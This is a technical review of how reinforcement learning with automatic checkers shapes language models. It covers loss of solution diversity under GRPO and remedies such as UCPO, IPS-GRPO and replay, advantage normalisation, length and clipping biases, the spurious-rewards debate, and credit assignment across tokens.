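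If a model has probability P of solving a problem in one attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − P)^k, however it divides P among different correct solutions. A model with only one correct solution to each problem could therefore have a perfect pass@64. Pass@k is nevertheless often treated as a measure of diversity, and Lochab and colleagues, for instance, describe it as capturing coverage over distinct correct solutions. A fall in pass@k means that some problems the model used to solve occasionally have become much harder for it. Losing alternative methods might cause that, if those problems needed the lost methods, but the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

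Results on coverage are mixed. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave a model 32 attempts at each problem in six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training it with Dr. GRPO. They also tested MaxRL on four of the benchmarks, using a single training run.

| Benchmark | Before training | After Dr. GRPO | After MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| AMC23 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
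| OlympiadBench | 62.8% | 54.6% | not tested |
| Minerva | 47.4% | 49.1% | not tested |
| AIME24 | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AIME25 | 20.0% | 21.1% | 16.7% |

Dr. GRPO clearly lowered coverage on two benchmarks and changed it only slightly on the other four. (Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.) MaxRL avoided most of the loss on AMC23. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, the two algorithms push the probabilities on any single prompt in the same average direction, so the difference may come from how much they weight easy and hard prompts. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker therefore does not always reduce coverage, and the choice of algorithm can make a considerable difference.

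### Can concentration destroy accuracy?

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that concentrating on one correct answer eventually ruins a policy's accuracy, whereas in the simple theory the policy remains correct. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, including GRPO, two related methods and versions with penalties for moving away from the reference model. Under all five, accuracy on AIME26 rose at first and then fell abruptly late in training.

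They defined strategies by how an update that makes one attempt more likely affects the others. If the gradients of two attempts' log-probabilities have a positive inner product, making one attempt more likely also makes the other more likely. Attempts form a strategy when their gradients have positive inner products with each other and they have similar relations to all other attempts. This definition accounts for shared parameters, which the single-logit theorem leaves out. It also corresponds roughly to ordinary solution methods. When another language model sorted correct mathematics solutions by method, pairs with the same method had much larger inner products than pairs with different methods.

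According to one theorem, GRPO and its relatives move nearly all the probability for a problem onto a single strategy, as long as accuracy has not yet collapsed. According to another, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across the test set to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that concentration must eventually push the model below this minimum and lower its accuracy.

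The claim that concentration leads to failure is the weaker part of the argument. A policy that uses one correct strategy for each problem has perfect accuracy but very little diversity within problems. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to this on graph colouring. Accuracy should suffer only if the remaining strategy is wrong, or if the model starts using one strategy on problems that it doesn't fit.

Two runs on the algebra tasks of ModeBench show that a model with almost no diversity can have either high or low accuracy. Under MaxRL, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved within eight attempts rose from 23% to 37% and then fell to zero, much as Huang and colleagues describe. A second run, which also trained on stored solutions, ended at 74% with a diversity of only 0.017. There was only one run of each kind, but both had almost no diversity, so something other than concentration must explain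 the difference in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal. They add up the gradients of a group of attempts with respect to the model's token scores, then divide the squared length of the sum by the sum of the squared lengths. The result is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and rises as they align. In their runs, it passed a threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed, but it did so early in training, so it is a poor guide to when the collapse will come. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, concentration did not necessarily lead to collapse. They attribute this to the small number of possible answers, which violates a condition of their second theorem.

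Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try four different methods on each problem and adds a penalty if some methods gain probability faster than others. Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME26 with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. Suggesting the methods without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3%, so the penalty seems to be the important part. But the comparison doesn't test the penalty without the suggested methods, so the improvement may require both.

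### Removing the advantage of frequent answers

If the probabilities of equally correct answers diverge because the policy samples some more often than others, cancelling the effect of sampling frequency should preserve diversity. Several remedies do this in different ways, so they can be used to test the explanation.

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, redivides the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct answers in a group. Each sampled correct answer gets a larger share the less probable it is under the current policy. Suppose that a group contains correct answer A three times and correct answer B once, and that A is three times as probable as B. GRPO gives A three times as much total advantage as B, while UCPO at full strength gives them equal totals. The sum stays the same, so UCPO does not increase the overall reward for being correct.

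Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Average pass@1 fell by 2.0 points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the other two. The largest improvement over GRPO, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24, amounts to four problems out of 30. GRPO is also a weak baseline, since it is not designed to preserve diversity. UCPO's average pass@64 was only 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than that of the best competing method for each model.

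The evidence for UCPO is stronger on a more direct measure, the share of equations in a correct solution that do not appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.215 for UCPO, 0.182 for GRPO and 0.187 for the best rival. Adding a bonus for uncertainty at individual tokens did not make the solutions more varied. The method that does this scored 0.181, although its pass@64 was almost as high as UCPO's on the larger DeepSeek model.

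On ModeBench, UCPO did much worse, raising the smallest model's average diversity by no more than 0.02 compared with Dr. GRPO. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran it with fixed settings and did not tune it for their tasks, so this is not a fair estimate of what it can achieve. But there is also reason to expect a weak result, because UCPO can only divide advantage among answers in the current group and so cannot favour another mode when all the correct answers in that group use the same one.

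### Dividing the reward by frequency

IPS-GRPO, the correction that Sinha and colleagues used in their grid experiment, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group. In a group of ten with three samples of A, one of B and six wrong answers, each A gets 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 and B gets 1/0.1 = 10, so each outcome's rewards total 10. Subtracting the group's mean reward, which is now 2, leaves a total advantage of 4 for A and 8 for B, so B catches up. In their idealised analysis, training stops changing the probabilities when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally rewarded outcomes are then equally likely.

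The test used Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and three kinds of puzzle whose valid answers can all be listed. The score is the share of those answers that the model produces over repeated sampling.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions that fit partial data | 9.5% | 61% |

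These large differences agree with the frequency explanation, but the comparison is less than ideal. The only other baseline was FlowRL, which is meant to match the distribution of rewards and did no better than GRPO on two of the tasks and slightly better on the third. The 44% is also the best result from 15 combinations of two settings, the group size and a limit on how strongly the method can boost rare outcomes. The other combinations gave 18% to 42%, all above GRPO's 16%, so the choice of settings changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

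### Practising solutions that no longer come up

Both of these methods can strengthen a solution only after the policy samples it. The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues removes this requirement. Whenever the model finds a new correct mode for a training prompt, the algorithm stores one example of it. The algorithm then goes through the prompts in turn and trains the model on all the stored examples for each prompt with equal weight, alongside the usual updates. The researchers combine this method with MaxRL as Re:Max and with Dr. GRPO as Re:Dr.

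If k modes are stored and one has probability p, replay pushes that mode's logit at a rate proportional to 1/k − p. As p approaches zero, this push approaches its maximum, while the push from ordinary training disappears. A stored mode can therefore never vanish in this idealised model.

Replay raised average diversity and accuracy in all three model sizes, with either algorithm. Results for the smallest model, averaged over the five domains, help to explain why:

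| Training | Diversity | Prompts solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 44% |
| Dr. GRPO with 50% more training | 0.013 | 43% |
| Dr. GRPO with groups of 24 instead of 16 | 0.008 | 44% |
| Replay of one solution per prompt | 0.22 | 71% |
| Replay of one solution per mode | 0.37 | 75–80% |

More sampling had almost no effect, which suggests that the original runs were not simply too short. But replaying a single solution per prompt produced more than half of the gain in diversity, even though it can't balance one mode against another. Much of the benefit must therefore come from regularly training on any correct answer, which prevented the near-total collapse seen in the baseline.

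The cleanest test of the frequency effect compares two versions of replay that differ only in how they weight stored modes. One weights all modes equally, and the other weights each mode by how often the model had recently produced it. In the smallest model, equal weights gave about 0.32 more solutions per eight answers, averaged over the domains, with no clear difference in accuracy. The average gain was positive for all five seeds. So frequency reduces diversity, and this effect is separate from the benefit of practising past successes.

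Replay still increased diversity after d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned the baseline, Dr. GRPO. They tried eight configurations for each domain and chose the most accurate. In the two domains for which they report the comparison, tuning raised the baseline's diversity to only 0.05 (graph colouring) and 0.09 (meal planning), and replay added a further 0.71 and 0.47. They did not tune the rival methods this way, and GAPO, which reweights answers by how often their mode appears in the current group, gained more diversity than Re:Max in meal planning. The evidence that replay improves on Dr. GRPO is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on the other methods.

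Some gains also depend on what counts as a different solution. In Python, a function that returns 3 as a divisor of 18 and one that returns 6 count as different solutions. If a divisor and its counterpart count as the same solution, Re:Dr's advantage at the second difficulty level shrinks from 0.43 to 0.08 solutions per eight answers.

### Changing what the policy should resemble

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's ratios between equally rewarded answers, at least at the optimum, so it should work well where the reference model is already varied. It did in meal planning, where the smallest model started with a diversity of 0.91. Dr. GRPO with a strong penalty ended at 0.93 and solved 83% of prompts within eight attempts, while Re:Dr ended at 0.56 and solved 80%. In algebra, the same penalty produced a diversity of only 0.10 and limited the share of solved prompts to 21%, compared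 with 82% for Re:Dr.

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, keeps the KL penalty but changes the rewards. It picks one highly rated answer as an anchor. Every other answer above a chosen reward threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's probability to that answer's under the reference model. For outcomes A and B, with reference probabilities of 30% and 10% and β = 0.2, A as the anchor keeps its reward of 1 and B gets 1 + 0.2 × ln 3, or about 1.22. In the formula for the penalised optimum, this bonus exactly cancels the difference between the reference probabilities, so the two outcomes are equally likely at the optimum, though training may not reach it.

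Another option is to change the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recommends penalties that preserve more of the reference model's answers, an approach it calls DPH-RL. One is the forward KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of q/p over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's own. For a policy with one logit per outcome, it adds a push of β × (q − p) to each logit, which stays close to βq even when an answer's probability p is near zero. The usual KL penalty has little effect on rare answers because the ordinary gradient multiplies it by p. Replay works the same way as the forward KL penalty, but with equal shares in place of the reference model's probabilities.

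Li and colleagues also recommend a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average. In the same simple policy, its push on an answer disappears as p approaches zero, as the usual penalty's does. This may help explain why GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty was among the recipes that collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiments, even though Li and colleagues report better diversity with the penalties they recommend. Huang and colleagues did not test the forward KL divergence, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the collapse.

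### When does the loss matter?

If a user needs only one correct answer and all correct answers are equally useful, a model that always gives the same one is as useful as a model that varies its answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues themselves caution that extra solutions are not necessarily valuable and may be riskier or more expensive.

Concentration matters when an option becomes unavailable. The researchers drew four correct answers per prompt, then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. The chance that at least one answer still worked was 20 percentage points higher for Re:Dr than for Dr. GRPO in graph colouring, and 10 points higher in meal planning. The difference was 0.1 points in algebra, where neither model had much variety.

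Other tasks need many different answers from the start. In drug design, a researcher may want a long list of candidate molecules, because many will fail later tests. Sinha and colleagues applied their frequency correction to a model that proposes molecules and counted the distinct ones above a strict quality threshold. It found 1,580, while REINVENT, an established method, found 418 with the same number of evaluations. (REINVENT differs from IPS-GRPO in more than the frequency correction, so not all of the gain need come from that.)

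Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities when the model generates text, is an easy way to look for alternatives after training. It recovered almost no alternatives for the smallest model on ModeBench. In graph colouring, no temperature between 0.5 and 2 raised the diversity of the Dr. GRPO version above 0.02, while the replay version had a diversity of 0.56 at the normal temperature. For GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 did increase the number of distinct solutions in eight answers, from 0.67 to 1.15, but the share of correct answers fell from 62% to 56%.

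The loss is most serious when the checker misses a difference in quality. The shortcut and the full leap-year rule pass the same tests, and the shortcut starts out five times as probable. If training concentrates on one of them, it will probably be the shortcut. A developer who later adds the year 2100 to the tests may then find that the model hardly ever writes the full rule.

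## How can the same score carry a different weight from one example to the next?

GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so two programs that pass a checker on different tasks can both receive a reward of 1 while one has an advantage seven times as large as the other's.

### The rest of the group

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

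If rewards are 1 and 0 and a share m of the answers is correct, the mean is m and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Each correct answer then has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m). For groups of eight, this gives:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total advantage of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
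| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single correct answer among seven failures therefore gets as much advantage as seven correct answers beside one failure get together. (Human learners also rescale rewards by context, though not by this formula.)

Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong produce no update. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which studies how to choose training prompts, calls these groups silent. When the model solves a prompt half the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, only 33.7% do, so about two-thirds of groups produce no update.

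Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt contributes on average. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the prompt's contribution in large groups is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it. A prompt with a 50% success rate therefore counts 5.3 times as much as one with a 5% success rate without the division, but only 2.3 times as much with it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies these formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates as a stand-in for those of a policy in training. With the division, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal instead of 13.9%, while problems of medium difficulty supply 17.5% instead of 22.8%.

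### Do easy prompts cause the most concentration?

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) argue in *F-GRPO* that updates on easy prompts can take probability away from correct answers that happened not to be in the sampled group. Lochab and colleagues cite them for the stronger claim that easy prompts drive the strongest concentration. That claim is surprising at first, because a correct answer to an easy prompt has a small advantage.

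This happens partly because there are many such answers, and their advantages add up. It also happens because, once wrong answers have little probability left, a common correct answer also takes probability from the rarer correct ones, which is why outcome B declined late in training in the earlier example.

The simple policy with one logit per outcome shows how hard and easy prompts differ. Suppose GRPO uses large groups, and correct answer A is three times as probable as correct answer B on both a hard prompt and an easy one.

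| | Hard prompt (12.5% correct) | Easy prompt (87.5% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a correct answer | 2.65 | 0.38 |
| Initial growth rate of A's probability | +51% | +11% |
| Initial growth rate of B's probability | +35% | −6% |
| Initial growth rate of the ratio of A to B | 17% | 17% |

The rates are per unit of idealised training time. The ratio grows equally fast on both prompts and would grow fastest at a success rate of 50%, so by this measure easy prompts don't cause the most concentration. But B loses probability outright only on the easy prompt. As the policy improves, more prompts become easy, so training spends more of its time in this phase.

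Plyusov and colleagues also calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a given rare solution. If the policy succeeds with probability s, the rare solution has probability τ and the group has N answers, this happens with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (s − τ)^N − (1 − s)^N

With s = 80% and τ = 8%, the chance that a group misses the rare solution and still produces an update is 29% for groups of two, 44% for groups of eight and 7% for groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare solution. This chance is no lower on hard prompts. With s = 20% and τ = 2%, it is 68% for a group of eight, so the risk on easy prompts comes from what the update does after a miss.

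Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − m)^γ. With γ = 0.5, the advantage of 0.38 in a group with seven correct answers shrinks to 0.13, while the 2.65 of a lone correct answer falls only to 2.47. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | One attempt | Within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
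| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

The dip at eight fits the calculation. F-GRPO's result is weaker evidence about easy prompts than it looks, because F-GRPO also shrinks the average update. Lowering the learning rate to match that reduction produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained within 256 attempts. On three benchmarks outside the mathematics training, GRPO scored 55.9%, the lower learning rate 57.9% and F-GRPO 63.3%, so the weighting by difficulty does seem to matter there.

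F-GRPO also raised the rate of success within many attempts on a maze task with exactly one correct route per prompt, although there were no alternative solutions to preserve. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the texts of correct answers to the same problem differed more under F-GRPO than under GRPO, which is more direct evidence that F-GRPO preserves diversity.

### Dividing by length

In its original form, GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens. If two correct answers both have an advantage of 1, each token has a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore changes the probability of each token in the shorter answer ten times as much, assuming the tokens are equally sensitive to the update.

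In the policy with one logit per outcome, this is the same as cutting the longer answer's advantage to a tenth of the shorter one's. If two correct answers start out equally probable, the shorter one then becomes more probable than the longer one. Among wrong answers, the bias favors longer ones because they get a smaller penalty per token.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying why models write longer answers during reinforcement learning. They suspected that the division by length was partly responsible for the growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the models were learning to reflect. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

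When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its answers became longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after rewards had begun rising more slowly, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this further growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, with similar accuracy.

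The experiment removed two divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) separately derives the same bias and reports that training on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. This would be expected if weak penalties on long wrong answers cause much of the growth.

Liu and colleagues found the division by length in all five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that they examined, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it. They speculate that it came from code for pretraining, where the division is harmless because all sequences have the same length.

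### Clipping

PPO and GRPO can make several updates from one batch of samples. To keep the policy from moving too far, they use the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it falls below 1 − ε.

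With the common clipping setting ε = 0.2, a rewarded token that started at a probability of 1% stops being pushed up once it reaches 1.2%, and one that started at 50% stops at 60%. A token that started at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Equally rewarded tokens can therefore have very different room to grow within one batch. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to give rare tokens more room.

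Clipping could strengthen a behaviour even if a coin toss decided each reward. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on a token would cancel on average. But for the token that started at 90%, clipping removes downward pushes once its probability drops below 72% and never removes upward ones, so its probability rises on average.

### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained several models with GRPO and deliberately poor rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 300 training steps its accuracy had risen by these amounts:

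| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 points |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

The results depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. The two OLMo2 models made significant gains only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama 3 models improved little or got worse under the spurious rewards.

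In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which favours what a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code in its solutions, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. After training, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

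Writing code more often can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had not changed, a model that always wrote code would have solved 60.9% of the problems, a gain of 11.5 points. Training with random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points. Either the answers with code also became more accurate, or switching to code helped more than the initial averages suggest.

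*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, which is that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On RandomCalculation, a benchmark of newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

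Shao and colleagues' own results on contest problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and rewards based on the correct answer raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Leaked data and clipping are compatible explanations. Clipping could explain why uninformative rewards strengthen common behaviour, and answers memorised from leaked data could explain why strengthening that behaviour raises the test score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, disputes that clipping supplies a useful learning signal and finds that under random rewards it mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and some researchers attribute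 these gains to the strength of the initial model. The review considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that retrieve memorised answers. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have improved on some of those questions for other reasons, so this evidence depends partly on the explanation it is meant to support.

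### What the baseline changes

The baseline is a number subtracted from every reward for a prompt, and textbooks treat it as a way to reduce noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) expresses the usual view that it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. It also leaves the average update unchanged, but it changes each individual update, and the order of those updates can decide where training ends.

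Suppose two correct answers, A and B, are equally probable and both earn 1, while wrong answers earn 0. In the policy with one logit per outcome and a learning rate of 1, each sample of A shifts the log-ratio between them by 1 − b in A's favour, where b is the baseline. Each sample of B shifts it equally far the other way, and wrong answers leave it unchanged. The first correct sample therefore moves the log-ratio by 1 when the baseline is 0, but by only 0.1 when the baseline is 0.9. Random sampling breaks the tie much faster with the lower baseline, although the average shift is zero in both cases.

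*Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result, using a problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among three options and learns from samples with the natural policy gradient. With the baseline that minimises noise, the policy has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior option, whereas with a particular noisier baseline it reaches the best option with probability 1. The least noisy baseline is therefore not always the safest. Language models learn with other update rules and for a limited time, so the theorem doesn't show how often they settle on an inferior option in this way.

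### Equally accurate reward models

A learned reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose two reward models both score the full leap-year program higher than the shortcut, but one gives them 1 and 0 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.50. Developers usually measure accuracy by how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, so the two are equally accurate on this pair. But under the plain policy gradient, the first model pushes the programs' probabilities apart 100 times as strongly.

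Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the rewards for a policy's own outputs vary little, the objective is nearly flat around that policy and training is slow, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can therefore produce faster improvement. How much the scores vary also depends on the policy, so training with the same reward model may be fast for one language model and slow for another.

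GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes differences of scale. In a group that contains just these two programs, both reward models produce advantages of 1 and −1. But the division scales up noise just as it scales up a small real difference. If the two programs were equally good and a reward model scored them 0.51 and 0.50 by chance, GRPO would still give them advantages of 1 and −1.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

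Developers sometimes add rewards for intermediate progress because success at the end is too rare to learn from. Potential-based shaping (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) adds these rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation a potential, a number that reflects how promising it is. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the potential after the step minus the potential before it. (If the task discounts later rewards, the designer first multiplies the potential after the step by the discount factor.) When the extra rewards are added up over an attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel. If every attempt starts from the same situation and ends with a potential of zero, shaping shifts all totals by the same amount and keeps their order.

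Suppose the coding model writes an outline and then the program. A sound outline has a potential of 0.5, and every other situation has a potential of 0.

| Attempt | Original rewards for the two steps | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outline, program passes | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Sound outline, program fails | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |
| Poor outline, program passes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

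A method that uses only total rewards learns the same thing from both sets of rewards. If a method instead credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, the outline's credit stays the same, but the program written after a sound outline gets 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 1 or 0, which has the same effect as a baseline of 0.5 for that step. Q-learning credits a step with its immediate reward plus an estimate of later rewards. Shaping means it can strengthen a sound outline straight away, without first having to learn that sound outlines tend to lead to working programs.

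Experiments with simple agents suggest that such interactions between rewards and learning methods are common. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent must find water before it can eat. They ranked thousands of reward functions by how long the trained agent avoided hunger. When they changed the learning rate, discount factor or algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. In a further study with 30 experts, 68% designed a reward function overfitted to their own choice of algorithm or settings. Unlike rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, these reward functions did not all have the same best policy, and 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy differed from what they intended. The rankings therefore show how strongly a reward function's effect depends on the learner,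 but not how much of that dependence would remain if every function had the same best policy.

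## Which steps of a rewarded attempt are strengthened?

Shaping can give a sound outline a separate reward before the program is written. In most training with an automatic checker, though, the only reward is a single score at the end, after hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the update has to spread the effect of that score over all of them. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) described the general problem that any machine that learns from success faces: each success follows a vast number of internal decisions, and the machine needs a way to divide the credit among them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

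Credit can be assigned over time, to the steps of an attempt (such as the tokens of an answer or the searches of an agent), or among parts, to the components of the learner that produced those steps. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an early attempt to divide credit among parts, in the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. In these systems, small rules activated one another. A rule that produced a good output received credit and passed credit back to the rule that had activated it. This "bucket brigade" supported useful chains of rules, but it also rewarded parasites, which were rules that activated useful rules and contributed nothing themselves.

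Backpropagation calculates the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to each of the network's parameters. This assigns credit correctly among the parameters only to the extent that the token's own credit is right. If a pointless comment has a positive advantage, the update adjusts the parameters to make that comment more likely.

### Discounting, traces and value estimates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms credit a step with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

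G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

Here R is the reward at each later step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 63% of its weight over 100 steps and 99.996% over 1,000. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) point out that discounting treats closeness in time as a sign of relevance. In a long coding session, the last formatting change before the tests pass would get more credit than the choice of algorithm at the start.

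Eligibility traces rest on a similar assumption. The algorithm keeps a record of how much each parameter has contributed to recent choices, and the record fades by a fixed factor at every step. When a reward arrives, each parameter changes in proportion to what remains of its record. The learner therefore doesn't have to wait for the end of an attempt, but recent and frequently repeated steps get the most credit whether or not they helped. (Animals, too, can come to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.)

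Credit can also be assigned using a learned prediction instead of recency. A value model, or critic, predicts the final reward from the situation so far, and each step gets credit for the change in that prediction. Suppose the critic predicts a 30% chance that the coding model's program will pass at the start, 90% once the model has written a correct check for division by 4, and still 90% after a pointless comment. The program then passes. The check gets a credit of 0.6, the comment 0 and the rest of the program 0.1, which add up to the advantage of 0.7 that the whole attempt would have had. This method assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate. If the critic has learned to predict a higher reward after comments, comments will get credit even when they are pointless.

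Enough attempts can correct a poor initial guess about which steps mattered, but a long delay before the reward means that many are needed. Corcoll and colleagues tested an alternative in Crafter, a game in which early actions make later achievements possible. They moved the rewards for technological achievements to the end of each episode, and PPO then performed close to the level of random play. They then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which earlier events explained the outcome, and moved the reward to those events without changing its total. PPO learned from the redistributed reward, and in episodes of up to 1,000 steps its policy scored about twice as high as with LaRe, a rival method that also uses a language model. The language model supplied knowledge about which actions lead to which achievements, which PPO would otherwise have had to learn by trial and error.

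### One score for every token

GRPO usually has no critic and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a success can strengthen harmful steps as well as useless ones. Suppose the coding model first claims, wrongly, that no year ending in 00 is a leap year, and then writes a program that passes. If the attempt beats the group's average, the false claim gets the same positive coefficient as the working code. (What such reasoning teaches beyond the task is a separate question.)

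In below-average attempts, training can make the opposite error and weaken correct steps. *AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies answers with several parts that a checker can score separately. In one task, a model predicts a product's weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. If the weight and dimensions are wrong, the total score can fall below the group's average, and GRPO then makes a correct answer about folding less likely, along with the reasoning behind it.

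Li and colleagues gave each part of the answer its own advantage and passed it back to the sentences that the part's tokens attended to most. Compared with GRPO, this reduced the relative error by 5.74 percentage points for weight and 2.80 for dimensions. The F1 score for folding, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 1.76 points. The comparison uses one trained checkpoint per method, and attention only estimates which sentence served which answer. Still, these improvements are what one would expect if the shared advantage had been penalising good reasoning.

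### When averaging removes useless steps

The errors of a shared advantage should cancel over many attempts, and a small calculation gives the conditions for this. Suppose the coding model adds a comment with probability c, and the comment has its own logit. An attempt with advantage A pushes this logit by A × (1 − c) if it contains the comment and by −A × c if it does not. The average is

c × (1 − c) × (mean reward with the comment − mean reward without it)

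If the comment makes no difference to the result, the two means are equal and the average push is zero. For example, the only correct answer in a GRPO group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. If c = 40%, that answer pushes the comment's logit up by 1.59 when it contains the comment and down by 1.06 when it doesn't. The first case occurs 40% of the time and the second 60%, so the pushes average to exactly zero. The pushes from the seven wrong answers also average to zero.

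*The Credit Assignment Problem* adds that errors seem to cancel in this way only if the same situations keep recurring. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, so the opening situation recurs. But long answers soon diverge, and the exact text before a comment may never appear again. The errors can then cancel only to the extent that the network treats different passages as similar.

Averaging fails when the useless step always accompanies success. In the simplest case, the model comments its code in every attempt. Then c is 1 and the average push is zero, even if the comments do some harm, because there are no attempts without comments to compare against.

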